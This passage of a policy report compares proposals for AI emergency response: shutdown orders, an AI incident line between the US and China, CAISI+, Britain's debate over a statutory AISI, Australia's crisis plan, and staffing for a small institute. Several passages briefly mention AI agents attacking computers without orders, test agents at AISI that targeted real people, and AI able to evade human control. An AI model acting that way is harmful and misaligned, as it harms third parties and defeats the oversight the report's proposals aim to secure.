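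That gap is serious because a hospital or a bank may depend on the same model that a criminal is misusing. The Bureau of AI warns that an order is a "paper control" if nobody has worked out what else will stop when the model does. Lieu and Moran's bill would partly solve this by requiring companies to be able to slow a system down as well as shut it off. California's recommendation that companies verify their containment plans is also useful, provided that somebody tests the plans on a running system.

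A government could hold drills with developers, using a model that few people need. Officials would learn how long an order takes to reach the right engineer, and important customers would find out whether their backups work. A drill that only disconnects customers would not test whether agents inside a company can be stopped, which is a separate technical problem.

### Models that no order can reach

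In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help with openly published models, but only at the right chokepoints. A government can give orders to the websites that host a model and the data centres that run it for many users, but it can do little about a copy on a private server in another country.

Britain also cannot control closed models run abroad. It could order internet providers to block a foreign service, but that would not stop someone elsewhere from using the model to attack British computers.

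*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the June order was hard to sustain because other developers still offered comparable abilities. Anthropic's extra safeguards explain at least as well why the government lifted the order. But the article's argument will get stronger as more developers catch up, and an order against one company will then achieve less.

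An emergency order can give defenders time to prepare. Open-weight models still trail closed ones, so if a government stopped a closed model with a new and dangerous ability, defenders might have a few months to repair their software before anyone could download a similar model. If the dangerous model were itself open, they would have no such head start, and the best defence would be to have fixed the software already.

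### A line between Washington and Beijing

A government that finds a dangerous model in another country has to ask that country for help. It may also need to explain that an AI agent attacking another country's computers is acting without orders, before that country treats the attack as deliberate. Before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, American officials announced plans for an incident line with China on AI risks. The two-day summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

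The model for such lines is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. It helped because both governments wanted to avoid a nuclear war and staffed the line at all hours. China and the United States have had less success. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart the same day, but China declined.

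An AI incident line between the United States and China would need people at both ends who are authorised to answer. They would also need technical help, since a caller might have to describe an AI agent's behaviour or send the address of a server. China's emergency system could pass a warning up to the State Council. In the United States, at least four agencies and a presidential task force share the work on frontier models, so a Chinese official with an urgent warning would first need to know which one to call.

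The United States and China might also each suspect the other of blaming an AI agent for a deliberate attack. Neither could check the other's account without records that it would be reluctant to request and the other would be reluctant to share. Regular contact about small incidents would help, because officials who had already exchanged a few accurate reports would have some reason to believe the next one.

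## What do proposals for new or stronger institutes ask for?

The main American proposals would create a larger technical body that could also help the government in an AI emergency. The British proposals would mostly create legal powers over developers, but their supporters disagree about whether the AI Security Institute (AISI) should hold them. An Australian proposal asks for a crisis plan for the country's existing agencies rather than a new institute.

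| Proposal | Who would do the work | Legal basis | Access to models | Role in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI+ (US, about 2025) | A much larger centre in the Commerce Department | New statute, at first for five years | Voluntary, while the White House studies whether to ask for more | Warns the president and security officials |
| Rapid response team (US, 2023) | A federally funded research centre | Existing law and contracts | Cooperation with industry | Coordinates the response |
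| Statutory AISI (UK petition, 2025) | AISI | New statute | Legal right to test before release | Could block a dangerous model |
| AI Bill (UK committee, 2026) | A new regulator | New statute | Prior approval for high-risk systems | Could take a system off the market |
| Crisis plan (Australia, 2026) | Existing agencies | Changes to the crisis framework and perhaps to infrastructure law | Contacts with developers agreed in advance | Brings companies, experts and officials together |

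### CAISI+, a centre with crisis duties

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from about mid-2025, proposes expanding the US centre at NIST into a much bigger body called CAISI+. It would stay in the Commerce Department and have 80 to 150 technical staff. The Federation estimates that CAISI+ would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. Even the lowest yearly figure is almost seven times the centre's current funding. Congress would provide the money, and a NIST foundation might raise more if that fell short, which could be awkward if AI companies were among the donors.

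CAISI+ would have separate directorates for evaluation, emergencies and research. The evaluators would test frontier models for dangerous abilities and for signs of deception or power-seeking. The researchers would work on making AI reliable and keeping it under control.

The emergency duties are the most unusual part. By law, the director would be the principal AI-risk adviser to the president and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. The director could put a warning in the president's daily intelligence briefing, call an emergency meeting of the council's senior committees, and issue "Critical AI Threat Warnings" through channels like those used for terrorism warnings, but could not give orders to companies.

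An adviser like this would have been useful in June 2026, when no law specified whose technical advice the commerce secretary needed before restricting two Anthropic models. Congress would at least have known whom to ask for the evidence. However, the Federation doesn't propose a fixed term for the director, so the White House could still remove a director whose warnings it disliked.

CAISI+ would also need its own computers, because some tests require a model's weights and foreign spies would want to steal them. The Federation cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The difficulty is securing the core facility, which would have no connection to outside networks and would have to withstand attacks by a hostile state. The Federation cites researchers who say no existing data centre or AI company can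 withstand such attacks. Without such a facility, CAISI+ could not safely hold the weights of a closed model.

The Federation proposes that CAISI+ start with the existing voluntary agreements on access to models and add procedures for getting access in an emergency. The White House would then review existing laws and tell Congress whether the centre needed new powers, such as a right to see models or to demand evidence after an incident.

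The Federation wanted CAISI+ to reach full capacity by early 2027, but the centre's budget has not changed, and the NSA now decides which models the government reviews. If Congress funded CAISI+ now, it would have to divide the work between the centre and the NSA. Biological weapons and loss of control would be obvious subjects for the centre, since the NSA's review covers only hacking.

### What an act of Congress would change

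The Federation reports that members of both parties have introduced bills in both chambers to establish the centre in law. In 2024, committees in both chambers approved similar bills for what was then the US AI Safety Institute, but neither passed before that Congress ended.

When Congress "authorises" a body, it gives that body a legal existence and a list of duties. The money comes from a separate spending law, so Congress could authorise the centre and still leave it with $10 million a year. Authorisation also would not automatically give the centre the right to see a model. A fixed term for the director and a duty to publish are the clauses that would help most against political interference, and they cost almost nothing.

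The Federation suggests authorising the centre for five years at first, with yearly reports to Congress and an independent review in the third year, and later authorising its core functions permanently. A time limit would force Congress to reconsider the centre as the technology changed. It would also let opponents close the centre by doing nothing, as happens to many American programmes whose authorisation runs out.

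### The research-centre model

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the president on AI, recommended an "AI Lead Rapid Response Team" in *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023). The proposal came in October 2023, weeks before the United States announced its institute, and named a different host, a federally funded research and development centre. A university, non-profit or company runs such a centre for the government under a long-term contract. The Commerce Department would lead the sponsorship, with help from departments such as Defense and Energy.

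The team would catalogue incidents, record weaknesses in AI systems, test models and recommend fixes. It would also plan how to respond to AI threats to businesses, civilian agencies and the armed forces, including chemical and biological ones. The committee named no budget and wanted to use existing funds as far as possible.

It took the idea from the first computer emergency response team. The Pentagon's research agency set that team up in 1988, after a self-copying program spread to thousands of computers on the early internet. The agency chose the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which already had a government contract and suitable staff, and the team was running a basic service within several months.

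A host like this can pay more than the civil service and is used to handling both classified information and companies' secrets. A commerce secretary could not rename it in a press release, though its sponsors could still change its tasks or end its contract.

The comparison with 1988 is less helpful on what the team would do in an emergency. A computer emergency team can usually publish a warning and a fix that thousands of users install themselves. Users can't fix a closed AI model, so the team would have to persuade the company that controls it to change or withdraw it. The committee did not propose giving the team the power to require this.

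### Who should hold the legal powers in Britain?

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), reports that the government has not introduced a law on this. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the AI Security Institute would gain binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, described the institute's research and said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use.

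Some campaigners want AISI itself to become the regulator. ControlAI, a British campaign group, would make it an independent body that sets and enforces safety standards for frontier models. A May 2025 petition, listed on the website Parallel Parliament as *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (2025), would have let AISI test models before release, block dangerous ones, and place teams inside other regulators. The website projected that the petition would end with 84 signatures.

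A "statutory footing" can also mean something much more modest, such as an act that only protects AISI's existence and its director. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*, reports that speakers at an event in Parliament on 7 September asked for a statutory footing alongside a licensing system for advanced AI. Such an act would meet the first demand without creating a licensing system.

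Other proposals would create a separate body. Lord Chris Holmes' *AI Regulation Report 2* (2025) argues for his private member's bill, which would create an AI Authority to monitor how well the whole regulatory system works. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September by a committee of MPs and peers, goes much further, calling for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator with strong sanctions.

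Under a plan from the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a system that posed a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could provide or use it, and the regulator could take systems off the market. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) counts 20 formal recommendations. One would ban the development of very powerful AI that risks serious, widespread harm, including AI able to evade human control. According to the committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), regulators currently can't test AI systems before release or stop a release.

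The committee's regulator would cover a huge field. Much of the evidence concerned face recognition, the profiling of prisoners and software that flags workers for discipline. These problems need lawyers and experts on discrimination more than people who can build a cyber range. AISI's testers could advise the regulator on frontier models, but a merged body might give those models less attention because it would also have to oversee thousands of ordinary products.

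The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee focused more on frontier AI in its November report. The gaps it lists include the lack of a legal right to see models or a power to halt their use. It warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". But it wanted to protect that cooperation, which it said had made AISI's work possible.

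### The British government's answer

The UK government had two months to answer the human rights committee. The campaign group Privacy International says in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed with no commitments.

At Labour's autumn conference, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his claim that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, partly because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers of the law firm CMS thought he was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a civil lawsuit, which is different from a ban. Copyright law also does little about models that American companies train in the United States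 and sell to British customers, which is how most frontier models reach Britain.

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, made a better argument on 6 December, when he told the BBC that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it passed a law, and that no country could pass one by itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that he also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty. Officials similarly fear that AISI would lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

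### Australia's case for a crisis plan

An AI emergency may need quick decisions from people who have never met. *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), an article in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, argues that Australia should prepare for this. The country's crisis framework assigns a lead minister and a coordinating department to each type of hazard it lists, but AI is not listed, so officials would probably treat an AI incident as a cyber incident.

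This would sometimes be a mistake. The framework defines a cyber incident by damage to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A chatbot that explains how to make a biological weapon damages none of these, so the cybersecurity minister might not be the best person to lead the response.

The article proposes making AI incidents a separate category and writing a plan for them. Officials would get to know developers, data centre operators and outside experts in advance. They would agree who could authorise each response, such as restricting a model or isolating affected systems, and what else might stop working as a result. National exercises would test the plan. The government would also check whether its critical infrastructure law covers the companies that provide large-scale AI computing.

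The Medicare breach of June 2026, four months after the article appeared, supports part of this. OpenAI reported the breach to a general public inbox, a mistake that an agreed contact list could have prevented. But an AI agent breaking into a government website fits the existing cyber category, so a separate category would have helped less than a contact list.

The plan would cost far less than a new institute and would give the existing one a defined job in a crisis, but it would not give anyone new powers over a foreign developer. Australia has since begun to consider such powers. MLex's *New parliamentary committee on AI to be established in Australia* (2026) reports that in August the government backed an opposition proposal for a committee to examine AI's effect on national security and whether existing laws are adequate. In November the government announced its planned regulator.

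### Legal powers or developers' trust?

Reynolds worries that companies will stop selling their newest models in Britain. That risk depends on what the law requires. The European Union can already demand access to the most powerful models on sale there, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still sell to Europeans, so companies evidently don't refuse such terms on principle. They might not accept the same terms from a British government, though, because the EU's economy is about five times the size of Britain's. Prior approval would be a bigger burden than a right of access because it could delay every launch.

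Australia will be a good test of Reynolds's argument, because its economy is smaller than Britain's and its government plans to penalise developers that refuse independent checks. If developers stay there, the argument will look much weaker. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, already maintains that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

The officials' fear about early access is harder to dismiss, because no law can compel a company's engineers to be frank with AISI's testers. But remaining an advisory body did not protect AISI's access in September 2026.

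A separate regulator, as in Australia's plan, would preserve more of companies' trust in the testers than ControlAI's design, because the law could limit what testers tell the regulator. Testers might have to report a dangerous ability that a company refuses to address, but not every weakness it has already fixed.

Parliament could also apply the right of access only to companies without a working agreement with AISI. Companies that cooperated would notice little difference. If the White House asked a company to withhold a model, the company could reply that British law required it to share the model. That reply would not help if Washington issued a binding order, and the right of access would not cover models that the company did not sell in Britain.

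The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* says that Britain may eventually need a regulator for frontier AI, but notes that the timing is debated because the science of AI safety is still young. The state of the science is a reason to wait before giving anyone the power to block models, because a regulator needs a threshold it can defend in court. A right of access would help the science improve, so waiting for the science to mature is a poor reason to delay that right.

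### Should the testers also run the emergency response?

CAISI+ and the 2023 response team would both combine testing, research and emergency work. The case for this is strong because few people understand how a frontier model behaves, and during a crisis they would have little time to explain it to another agency. The original computer emergency team combined research and response for decades, but it mostly studied other people's software and did not run AI agents that could start an attack by themselves.

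Neither American proposal discusses what should happen if the testing body causes the emergency. AISI caused an incident in July 2026, when agents in one of its tests targeted real people. Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a written statement to Parliament in September, lists AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations that had reported incidents.

AISI was open about its mistakes and arranged an outside review, but it could have chosen not to. If it had also been Britain's emergency coordinator, its directors would have had to rate the severity of their own error and advise ministers on whether AISI should continue testing, while their staff were still searching the records. Even honest directors in that position might be slow to assume the worst.

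The Federation mentions the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, as a model for the power to demand evidence. The board's history is also an argument against putting that power in CAISI+. The board was once part of the Department of Transportation, whose air traffic controllers might have contributed to a crash. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975 so that it could investigate the department as freely as it investigated airlines.

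The July incident suggests a similar division of responsibilities for AI, though neither American proposal includes it. The national cyber or emergency agency would take charge, the institute would send experts to help, and an outside body would investigate any incident that began in the institute's own tests. Handovers between agencies can waste time, so the experts would need to practise with the agency beforehand.

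Rough reports that the British government is planning an "agentic AI incident response capability", which the magazine Computer Weekly likened to having first responders for AI. The government will almost certainly need AISI's specialists. Ministers should decide before the next incident who will take over the response if AISI's own agents are the problem.

### Build an institute, share one or use an existing agency?

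Ireland has no AI safety institute, and its parliament's AI committee has not made one its priority. BABL AI's *Irish AI Committee Calls for National AI Office and Stronger Rights Protections* describes a December 2025 report in which the committee asked for an independent National AI Office to coordinate policy and act as Ireland's contact point under the EU AI Act. In June 2026 the committee wanted the planned office moved out of government, according to FoxxeLabs' *Irish Oireachtas Committee Demands Independent AI Office as August Deadline Looms* (2026). A coordinator makes sense for Ireland because the EU AI Office can examine frontier models for every member state.

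A small country outside the EU has a harder choice. The example here is an imaginary country with no frontier developer, a national cyber emergency team and $8 million a year to spend, about what Singapore provides. The example does not come from a published plan, and the estimates are rough calculations from the budgets and staff numbers below.

| Institute | Yearly budget | Staff | Budget per person |
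|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI+, smallest version | $67 million | 80 technical | $0.84 million |
| CAISI+, largest version | $155 million | 150 technical | $1.03 million |
| AISI | About $80 million | Over 100 technical | Under $0.8 million |
| US institute in 2024 | $10 million | Roughly 12 | $0.83 million |
| South Korea's plan | $7–14 million | At least 30 | Up to $0.23–0.47 million |

The budgets also pay for computers, contractors and offices, so the amounts per employee are not salaries. At British or American spending per employee, $8 million would support about ten specialists. At South Korean levels, it might support 17 to 34, especially if a national laboratory lent them equipment.

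A ten-person institute could not cover every danger. In May 2024, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had just over 30 technical staff and had tested publicly available models in four areas, according to its *Fourth progress report*: hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomy. That is fewer than eight people per area, so a ten-person institute could cover one area about as thoroughly as AISI did then, or assign two or three people to each of the four.

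The small institute would also struggle to keep its own tests up to date. According to Narayan's statement, AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. If that continued, the length would grow about fivefold in the time it took to build a test that needed a year of work (2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3). The institute would do better to borrow difficult hacking tests than to build them.

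Staffing a single seat at an emergency desk day and night would take five people, half the staff, because a week has 168 hours and one person can cover about 33 of them after holidays, illness and training. The country's cyber emergency team should already have a duty officer, who could phone an AI specialist when necessary.

The institute also could not afford to store a closed model's weights securely. Setting up CAISI+ would cost as much as 19 to 34 years of this budget, though that figure covers more than secure computers. The testers would have to use closed models through the developer's ordinary service and could examine only open-weight models on their own machines.

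They could still use Inspect and published tests to check a new open-weight model within days of its release, and try to defeat its safeguards in the national language. They could also test AI products that local hospitals and ministries were about to buy. When AISI published a warning, they could tell ministers which of the country's own systems were at risk. But they couldn't promise ministers early notice of a dangerous closed model.

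Sharing an institute would remove some of these limits. Five such countries could pool $40 million and employ 40 to 50 specialists, more than AISI had in May 2024. That would be enough to build some difficult tests, and developers might take a joint request from five markets more seriously. But the members would have to agree where to put the institute, whose language to test first and who should hear first about a dangerous flaw. They would also have to trust one another with information about weaknesses in their banks and power grids.

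For this country, the best first step is probably to add two or three AI specialists to the cyber emergency team and agree emergency contacts with the main developers. The rest of the $8 million could pay for a small testing team and, if the neighbours are willing, a share of a joint institute. A separate national institute would have to spend part of its small budget on its own managers, lawyers and security staff before it tested anything.
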